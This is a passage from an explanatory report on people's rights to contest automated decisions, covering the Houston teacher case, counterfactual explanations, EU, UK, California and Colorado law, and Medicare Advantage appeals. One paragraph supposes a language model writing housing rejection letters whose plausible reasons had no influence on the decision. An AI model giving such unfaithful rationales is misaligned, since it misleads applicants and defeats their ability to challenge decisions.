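The district asked Smith to reject the teachers' claims without a trial. On 4 May 2017, he refused to reject their claim that they had no fair way to contest a dismissal. Due process entitles a public school teacher in Texas to learn the reason for her dismissal in enough detail to show any error in it. Smith relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court overturned the dismissals of two air traffic controllers over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not run their own tests. He saw the teachers' position as worse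 in one respect, since a drug test detects a physical substance by an accepted method, while experts disagree about how to measure a teacher's effectiveness. The district objected that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by making it disclose its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but wrote that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

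The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of having effective teachers. The constitutional test is very lenient, and their own expert had accepted that the scores correlate with teachers' effect on test results. Smith cited a Tennessee court's example of a measure that would fail the test, which was whether the Nashville Sounds baseball team had a winning season. The teachers could dispute whether the vendor had calculated a score correctly, but this part of the Constitution gave them little help in disputing whether the score was a good reason to fire someone.

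The decision only allowed the surviving claim to go to trial, and the parties settled in October 2017, before it was tried. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores, according to a union press release reproduced in *Good news VAM is dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). It also agreed to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees (*Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, American School & University, 2017). It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The settlement still allows the district to use a vendor that opens its calculations to teachers, but the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

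### Counterfactual explanations

Most teachers couldn't have done much with SAS's equations even if they had received them. A counterfactual explanation describes, without the equations, a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result, such as "had your income been $46,000, we would have approved the loan".

Suppose a lender starts every applicant on 20 points. It adds 1 point for each $1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 2 for each $1,000 of debt, and adds 3 for each year at the current address. It approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant earns $40,000, owes $6,000 and has lived at his address for two years, so he scores 20 + 40 − 12 + 6 = 54, and the lender refuses him. He would have reached 60 with an income of $46,000, debts of $3,000, or four years at the address. All three counterfactuals are true, and the lender chooses which one to send him.

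If a lender's notice to a rejected loan applicant mentions only his income, he won't learn that his debts also counted against him. Perhaps $4,000 of that debt belongs to another man with the same name. Without that mistake he would have scored 62 and got the loan, but the notice gives him no reason to check his debts, so he looks for a better-paid job.

He finds a job at $46,000 in another town and moves there. With no years at his new address, he again scores 20 + 46 − 12 + 0 = 54. The counterfactual was true only if nothing else changed. The lender was also free to change the pass mark of 60. Some more complex models would even approve him at $46,000 and refuse him at $47,000.

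Counterfactuals of this kind tend to assume that the decision was right and the person has to change, which is the criticism of "recourse" in the first section. They can also support a challenge if the deployer chooses them for that purpose. Joan's office could truthfully write "had your March pay been under $1,500, we would not have flagged you", which would tell her nothing useful. It could also truthfully write "had the contractor reported the $3,600 as $1,200 a month, we would not have flagged you", which would give her grounds for an appeal.

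Sometimes the most useful counterfactual is about something the person cannot change. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes how an automated system rejected a Finnish man's loan application. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could not use this to get the loan, but it gave him strong grounds for a discrimination complaint. A lender that tells applicants only about changes they could realistically make would not have given him this information.

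### What the EU Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to explain the assessment, and the attempt to enforce that order led to the case before the Court of Justice.

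The EU court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand the automated decision and challenge it, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied, but it does not have to hand over the algorithm. Sending CK a complicated formula, or a list of every step in the calculation, would not have been enough by itself, because she could not have understood it. A general statement that the company considers payment history and income would not have been enough either, because she could not have worked out from it what happened in her case.

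The CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy may have to give the protected information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* describes this as a new right for courts and authorities to obtain the information. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the disclosure can happen in closed proceedings. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, concludes that laws that automatically protect trade secrets from disclosure need revision.

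The Houston judge would have let SAS keep its secrets but stopped the district from using the scores. The European approach allows a compromise that was not available to him. A deployer can keep using a secret calculation if an authority or judge examines it and finds that the person has received enough information. CK might then never see the part that decided her case, and she would depend on a judge, who may not be a statistician, to notice a mistake that only she could recognise.

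### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on the right to an explanation, open for comment until 26 May. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations should always offer a general explanation of the kinds of data they may use and the overall weight of each factor. They should usually do this before they make any decision. On request, they should also give a personal explanation that covers the data that counted in the decision, the weights and intermediate scores, and how these led to the outcome.

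According to PPC Land, organisations normally have a month to answer a request and can take up to two more if it is complex. Someone like Joan, who has 30 days to ask for a review, could run out of time before the explanation arrives. Deployers can avoid this by putting the personal explanation in the decision letter.

The draft recommends giving a short overview first, with more detail for those who want it. It advises against telling a rejected loan applicant "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". Its preferred version explains that the lender rejected the application and that the size of the loan mattered most. This is clearer, but the applicant still doesn't know whether the lender would have approved a loan half as big.

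The authority sorts models by how well people can explain them. A few fixed rules or a small decision tree are easy to explain because anyone can follow the steps. Larger models may need tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to one result. The draft cites a study that found that no such technique currently explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, so organisations may have to add information of their own. The authority thinks no existing technique is sufficient for the most opaque models. An organisation that wants to use such a model for automated decisions must work out beforehand whether it can meet its duty to explain at all.

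The authority does not accept a large language model's own account of why it gave an answer, because the model cannot examine its parameters or its training. A model asked for the square root of 9 can answer 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9. This is a good reason to believe the answer, but it doesn't show how the model produced it. If a deployer had a language model reject housing applications and then write the rejection letters, the letters would give applicants plausible reasons that might have had no influence on the decision.

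In the programme for a 21 May workshop, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority promised the guidance for later in the year. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early October 2026, so the text could still change. Even after the guidance is final, courts may read the regulation differently.

### Are reasons for the decision enough?

One could object that the Dutch authority is asking for something that doesn't exist. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that many AI systems are opaque even to the organisations that provide and deploy them. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* points out that tools like SHAP and LIME offer insight into a model but leave its internal structure hidden.

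Feature attributions such as SHAP values can mislead even when they are calculated correctly. For example, a model might deduct 10 points from an applicant who has both changed jobs and moved house in the past year, but nothing for either alone. If the baseline is someone who did neither, SHAP assigns 5 points of the penalty to each factor. An applicant who reads this would think that not moving house would have saved him 5 points, when it would have saved him all 10.

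The other worry is that people who know how a system decides can game it. How much this matters depends on the input. If Joan's neighbours learn that the limit is $1,500 and earn less than that, they are following the rule. If a fraud detector treated forms submitted at 3 a.m. as suspicious, fraudsters who found out would submit them at another time, and the detector would lose a useful signal. The Dutch draft allows an organisation to leave something out if it can show a concrete risk of manipulation, but the organisation must still explain as much as it can and tell the person that it has left something out and why. This seems about right, although usually only the deployer will have evidence of the risk.

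Both objections are much weaker if deployers owe people reasons for the decision and not an account of the model. A human official who stopped Joan's benefit would have to state the facts and the rule, and explain how the rule applied, but nobody would ask him to explain how his brain worked. The office can give the same kind of explanation whatever software it uses, and Joan can check every part of it against her payslips and the regulations. The EU court's focus on procedure and principles points toward this approach, as does the previous section's proposal to check decisions against written norms.

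Reasons of this kind don't suffice in two cases. In the first, the official supplies them after the decision, and they aren't what produced it. The Finnish applicant could have received a plausible letter about his creditworthiness and never discovered that his sex and mother tongue had counted against him. Someone, though not necessarily the applicant, has to be able to examine the model to find that out.

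The other is the Houston case, where the score itself was the reason. "We are dismissing you because your index is −2.01" states the grounds honestly, but a teacher cannot challenge it unless she or an expert on her side can recalculate the number. Joan's flag, by contrast, only directs the office to a wage record that people can check without the software. So for a benefits office, I would put most of the effort into showing recipients the records and the rule. A deployer that treats a score as evidence in itself should let the person test the score. If the model or the vendor makes that impossible, the deployer should base the decision on something else.

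## Which automated decisions do current laws let people challenge?

The legal right to challenge an automated decision usually depends on how much the software contributed to it. European Union and British data protection law covers decisions that software makes by itself. California's privacy regulations apply when software replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and a Colorado statute applies when it "materially influences" a decision. Organisations often put a person between the software and the decision, and under a narrowly worded law this can remove the right to challenge.

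Two cases show which decisions each law lets people challenge. Joan's office stopped her benefit overnight without anybody looking at the flag. The lender refused Paul Renner, the loan applicant from the previous section, because he scored 54. He would have scored 62, above the pass mark, if his file had not included another man's $4,000 debt. His refusal could have happened in three ways. In the automatic refusal, the software turns him down within seconds. In the signed refusal, a loan officer sees the 54 and signs without opening anything else. In the considered refusal, the officer reads his bank statements and payslips, gives the score some weight and decides against him.

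The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) named four factors that determine whether a law of this kind covers a system: whether it processes personal data, how much judgment it exercises without meaningful human review, whether its output determines the decision or is only one input to it, and how serious the consequences are. The laws below differ mainly on the second and third factors, which are also the hardest to observe from outside the organisation using the system.

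### "Solely automated": Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must offer at least the three safeguards that Sarra ranked, including a way to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

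If Joan lived in the EU, her case would easily meet the trigger. But her benefits office would probably rely on a statute, so how she could challenge the automated stop would depend on that statute's safeguards. If no statute authorised the stop, it would probably be unlawful.

Paul's automatic refusal also meets the trigger. The signed refusal probably does too, because EU data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that a token human gesture does not take a decision outside Article 22. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. The considered refusal falls outside Article 22. Paul could still use the GDPR's general rights, which don't depend on automation, to see his data and have the false debt corrected, but the lender would not have to reconsider the refusal.

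### When a score counts as a decision: *SCHUFA*

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, and each company can then shift responsibility to the other. The agency says it only supplies a number and the lender decides. The lender says its staff decide, but it doesn't know how the agency calculated the number.

The EU Court of Justice considered whether a credit score can itself be an automated decision in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after getting an unfavourable score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency for the data behind the score and for the deletion of allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into,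 carry out or end a contract with the person. It reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection.

The judges set no figure for "strongly". They relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that refuses 990 of every 1,000 people below its pass mark looks much like the one in *SCHUFA*, unlike a lender that approves 300 of them. The refusal rate is only indirect evidence, because officers who study every file carefully may also refuse most low scorers if the score is accurate. A court would therefore want to know what the officers read.

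Paul's lender calculated its own score, so *SCHUFA* does not apply directly, and the question is still whether the officer's signature counts as real involvement. If an agency had supplied the score of 54, Paul could contest it with the agency, which could remove the other man's debt and recalculate. The agency couldn't give him the loan, so he would have to return to the lender with his corrected score of 62.

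### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may automate significant decisions, and would clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Paul's lender could more easily justify the automatic refusal, but Paul could still contest it because the proposal left that part of the article unchanged.

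The proposed amendment to Article 22 may never become law. In February 2026, the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, had a compromise text to examine (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the amendment. In mid-July, the GDPR part of the package was still before the Council and the European Parliament, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). The current Article 22 applies until both institutions agree on a text.

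### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Most automated decisions with significant effects no longer need one of the three exceptions. An organisation can make them on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

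UK law lets people challenge significant decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether a person's involvement was meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This inquiry is much the same as the one in *SCHUFA*, a ruling that British courts may take into account but need not follow. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the range of decisions people can challenge could change without a new Act.

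Paul's three refusals would probably have the same outcomes as in the EU. Joan would be better off in one way, because a British office would owe her all four safeguards even if a statute authorised the automated stop. But the Act does not require the office to hear from her before it stops the money.

### "Replaces or substantially replaces": California

California's regulations on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, have a compliance date of 1 January 2027. They apply when a business uses software to substantially replace human decision-making, which they define as using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Without that definition, the trigger would sound broader than Europe's, since software could substantially replace a person's judgment while leaving some of it in place.

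Taft's *Reminder* (2026) sets out three tests for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. In Paul's signed refusal, the officer may meet the knowledge and authority tests, but she fails the analysis test because she never opened his file, so the regulations treat the software as having replaced her. In the considered refusal she meets all three tests, so Paul has no rights under these rules.

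Where the rules apply, the business must give notice before it uses the software, explain on request how the software reached its output, and let people opt out in favour of another process. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan describes further exceptions, including one for software that a business uses in hiring or admissions solely to assess applicants' ability to perform, if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

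For someone in Paul's position, the appeal is probably more useful than the opt-out. He would have to opt out before he knew anything was wrong, and the officer reviewing his application might see the same false debt in his file. By the time he appeals, he knows he was refused and has had a chance to ask why.

The rules may not cover him anyway. They apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan gives these as roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. The privacy law also exempts personal information that lenders handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so the rules probably don't cover most of an ordinary loan file, even though they mention lending. Joan has no claim here either, because the law regulates businesses and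 its list of significant decisions doesn't include public benefits.

### Decisions based on a listed AI system: the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people obtain an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, even where a person takes the final decision. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for public benefits, so Paul's refusal could qualify even if a person had considered it carefully.

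The software must also be AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers how to generate its outputs. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The software in Joan's case compares a monthly wage with $1,500, so it probably isn't AI under this definition, and Article 86 might not cover her even though benefits are on the list. The same problem could arise with Paul's points system if somebody chose the points by hand, but it is less likely if the lender trained a model on past loans.

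Article 86 provides only an explanation. Paul could use it to find the false debt, but he would need another law to make the lender reconsider.

He may also have to wait before he can rely on it. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the amending law postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert records that law as adopted on 29 June 2026 and in force since 27 July. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one could argue that the right itself was not postponed. Even so, it would be hard to use while deployers and developers have no duty to keep the records and instructions that an explanation would draw on.

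### "Materially influences": Colorado

Colorado's law has the widest trigger. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It covers decisions about education, jobs, homes, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services that software materially influences. This means the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring people or narrowing the options. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the Act has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews. The signed refusal is clearly covered, and the considered refusal may be as well.

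The state's Department of Law, which writes the detailed rules, proposed presuming material influence in cases like these in its draft of 6 October. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the presumption would arise when a decision maker reviews a personal score, ranking or recommendation and makes a decision consistent with it. The deployer could rebut it by showing that the output was trivial, for example with evidence that the officer studied substantial primary evidence herself or had the expertise and authority to decide otherwise. Internal instructions to treat the score as authoritative would count against the deployer.

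Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the department should narrow the presumption to match the statute. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that the dispute at the public hearing on 26 October was over decisions in which the software and an independent reviewer reach the same result. Some speakers wanted the test to be whether the reviewer relied on the software. They are right that agreement doesn't prove influence, for the same reason that a high refusal rate proved little about the lender in *SCHUFA*. But it seems fair to make the lender produce the evidence, because the lender can find out what Paul's loan officer read and Paul cannot.

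Joan's case would meet the trigger even if a caseworker had confirmed the flag, but the Act would not help her. Although it covers decisions about public benefits, the department said in its October cover letter that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, and only encouraged them to comply voluntarily. Hiring a contractor may not change that, because under the October draft Joan's city would remain the deployer if it made the decision, even if another company ran the software.

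### What Colorado requires of a human reviewer

After an adverse outcome, Paul could ask how to correct false data and request "meaningful human review". The Act requires the reviewer to be trained and to have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and not default to the software's output. She must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limits, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. The definition does not mention time, though, and a trained reviewer with 200 files a day might fail to meet these requirements in practice.

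The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. Paul can have the $4,000 removed, but he needs the review to get the lender to replace his score of 54. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), the department's first draft, from August, counted rerunning a faulty decision as one type of review. The draft also required the deployer to give reasons specific to the person's evidence and, where possible, to suspend the adverse outcome during the review.

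The deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The October draft listed factors to weigh, including the harm, whether it is reversible, the value of the evidence available, the cost, and the deployer's size. It presumed that review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. Paul's lost loan probably doesn't reach that level, but his evidence is strong and easy to check. Suppose his lender refuses 20,000 people a year, a tenth of them ask for review, and each review takes an hour. That is 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time employee, which a lender of that size would struggle to call unreasonable.

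The same limit gives a reluctant lender an excuse to refuse a review, since the lender decides first whether it is worth the money. Under the adopted rules, a company that declines a review must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Since Paul cannot sue under the Act, this evidence may matter only if the attorney general asks for it.

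Under the October draft, deployers had 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review. The department adopted its rules on 19 November. Published summaries confirm the right to review and the burden of proof, but the 45-day deadline is best treated as proposed until the official text appears. The October draft also dropped the August version's explicit requirement to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. Without those reasons, Paul might not learn that his debts had counted against him.

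### The court order in Colorado

The adopted rules become final 20 days after publication, and a federal lawsuit may delay their enforcement further. xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April, the court entered an agreed order limiting the attorney general's power to enforce that law or its replacement. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions*, he may not open investigations or bring cases over violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction.

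xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), which puts the deadline at about 17 December. It may decide not to. If it does file and the judge refuses the injunction on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could pursue only violations after 15 March. He could not go back to a review that Paul's lender had wrongly refused in January. The Act would be in force throughout this period, but a lender that ignored it would face little risk from the state.

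### Deadlines and enforcement

| Law | Trigger | Right | Deadline | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision; a law that authorises automation sets its own safeguards | One month to answer a request, up to two more if it is complex | Data protection authorities; the person, in court |
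| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention and contesting the decision | Normally one month, up to two more if complex | The UK data protection regulator; the person, in court |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system | Explanation only | None stated; the main high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | National authorities, to which people can complain |
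| California privacy regulations | Software replaces human decision-making, as the three tests define it | Opt-out or human appeal, and an explanation on request | 15 business days to act on an opt-out; 45 days to answer an access request, extendable to 90 | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output materially influences the decision | Correction of facts, and human review where commercially reasonable | 45 days in the October draft | The attorney general only, subject to the court order |

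Colorado's law covers the widest range of decisions but is the hardest for individuals to enforce. A European whose lender ignores Article 22 can complain to a regulator, go to court and claim compensation. In Colorado, Paul can only report the lender and hope the attorney general acts. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the Act in its first year, assuming it would need less than half of one additional post. Companies may still comply on their lawyers' advice, but it is too early to know how many will.

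### Older rights that don't depend on software

Paul and Joan both have older rights under American law that apply whether or not software was involved. If a credit bureau reported the other man's debt as Paul's, he can dispute it under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. The bureau must normally investigate within 30 days and remove anything it cannot verify, and Paul can sue if it doesn't. Joan can argue in court that her city denied her due process by stopping her payment before she could reply, and she doesn't need to show how the city reached its decision.

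The two people whom the automation laws serve badly both have these rights and can enforce them personally. However, the credit reporting law would only get Paul a corrected file, and he would have to apply again. Colorado's Act would also require the lender to reconsider his application, if review is commercially reasonable and the attorney general is free to enforce the requirement.

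## Does human review correct wrong decisions?

Colorado's law would give Paul Renner a trained reviewer with access to the evidence and the power to reverse the decision to refuse him. He would get that reviewer only if he suspected a mistake and asked for a review. Many people who receive a wrong decision never ask, and reviewers uphold some of the wrong decisions that do reach them.

### Where wrong decisions drop out

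Joan's office wrongly stopped payments to 9,800 people. Its letter didn't mention the software or the wage record, so suppose only 60% of them realise the office made a mistake. A quarter of those people ask for a review within 30 days. Four in five of their requests reach a reviewer with the payslips attached, and she reverses three-quarters of those decisions.

| Stage | Share who get through | People left |
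|---|---|---|
| The office wrongly stops the payment | | 9,800 |
| The person realises that it is a mistake | 60% | 5,880 |
| The person asks for a review in time | 25% | 1,470 |
| A reviewer gets the request and the evidence | 80% | 1,176 |
| The reviewer reverses the flag | 75% | 882 |

These rates are hypothetical, and none looks scandalous alone, but together they leave 91% of the errors in place. A perfect reviewer would raise the number of corrected errors from 882 to 1,176, but doubling the number of people who ask for review would raise it to 1,764 even with the current reviewer, so at these rates the office should rewrite its letter before it retrains its reviewers.

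### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Some of the best real-world figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve certain treatments before they will pay. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. That comes to roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, and leaves about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

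In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials. The insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals overturned | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
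| Medicare Advantage, large insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 67% | Unknown |
| Medicaid managed care, large insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 47% | Unknown |
| Marketplace plans, large insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 43% | Unknown |

The 2025 rows come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which uses figures that insurers had to publish under a new federal rule. Medicaid covers people on low incomes, and Marketplace plans are policies that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act. The 2025 Medicare Advantage figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large companies, so the fall from 80.7% to 67% doesn't necessarily mean that insurers have become stricter. The rule also doesn't require insurers to report how many appeals they received, so outsiders can't work out how many denials stood.

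The nursing-facility row is from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Patients usually need these facilities for short-term nursing or therapy after a hospital stay. Even when an appeal succeeds, the wait can put them at risk. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that patients often stay in hospital for five or six days while the insurer decides an appeal about their next stage of care, and that each extra day adds to the risk of infections and falls.

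Many patients don't know that they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). That is a failure at the first two stages of Joan's table, and better reviewers wouldn't fix it.

### Did software make these denials?

The published figures don't separate denials that software produced from denials that a person made alone. Suspicion about software's role is clearest for naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processed half of the nursing-facility requests the inspector general studied. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers processed requests themselves, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials that patients appealed.

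The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, overrode doctors and led to premature denials of care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies that naviHealth is used to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents that may resolve this dispute. A Senate committee had already found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose each year while it was automating the process (reported in Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans*, 2024), but policy changes in those years could also have contributed to the rise.

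Federal guidance, as summarised by the Heart Rhythm Society (2024), allows insurers to use an algorithm to assist with a coverage decision but requires them to make sure that it follows the coverage rules. So even a full set of documents may show that software suggested decisions and staff signed them, in which case the signature would matter as much as it did in Paul's case.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

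The families' lawyers say the algorithm has "a 90% error rate", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The complaint bases this figure on denials reversed on appeal. People who appeal are not a random sample of people with denials, so the figure can't give the error rate for denials that weren't appealed.

The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure how often the original decisions were wrong, because it also depends on how many correctly flagged people appeal. In Joan's office, the reviewer reverses 882 of the 1,176 wrong flags that reach her. If 294 people who were overpaid also appeal and lose, the office will report that 60% of appeals succeed. If 1,764 such people appeal and lose, it will report 30%, even though a third of the flags were wrong in both cases.

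The error rate for nursing-facility denials is just as uncertain. Of every 100 denials, patients appealed 18 and won about 17. The error rate was therefore between about 17%, if the 82 denials nobody appealed were all right, and 99%, if they were all wrong. Those denials were more often right if doctors chose their strongest cases to appeal, as they may have done. But the sickest patients may have had the strongest cases and nobody to appeal for them, which would mean more of the 82 were wrong. The inspector general said only that the reversals raised concerns about denials nobody had appealed.

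The caveat about new evidence in *Mathews* also applies here. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has since sent a missing document. The insurer's incentives matter too. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care or Marketplace plans. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review makes insurers look harder at Medicare Advantage appeals, which might explain part of the gap between 67% and the other two rates.

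Measuring how often denials are wrong requires reviewing a random sample of them. The inspector general's office did this for a 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Its reviewers examined 250 denials issued by 15 large insurers during one week of June 2019 and concluded that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Applying the appeal success rate of over 80% to every denial would have overstated the share that were wrong about sixfold.

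The 13% error rate is not reassuring, however. Insurers reversed about 6% of all their 2019 denials on appeal. Even if every reversal had corrected a real error, about half of the errors would have remained. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of denials and the reviewers could judge only what was in the files.

### How often do reviewers accept wrong output?

Whether a real reviewer achieves the 75% used so far depends on what she can do and wants to do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight of an AI system: the person must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of her own actions, and have intentions that fit the role. The last condition matters because a reviewer with the payslips, an hour to spare and full authority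 may still uphold Joan's flag if her manager rewards her for money recovered.

Well-meaning reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The most direct experiments come from medicine, where researchers can plant wrong advice and know the right answer.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group saw recommendations without errors, while the other saw recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups had good advice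 on three of the cases, so the average probably understates the effect of the errors on the other three. The second group did worse even though its doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice.

The effect was larger in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), where Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 scans. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%.

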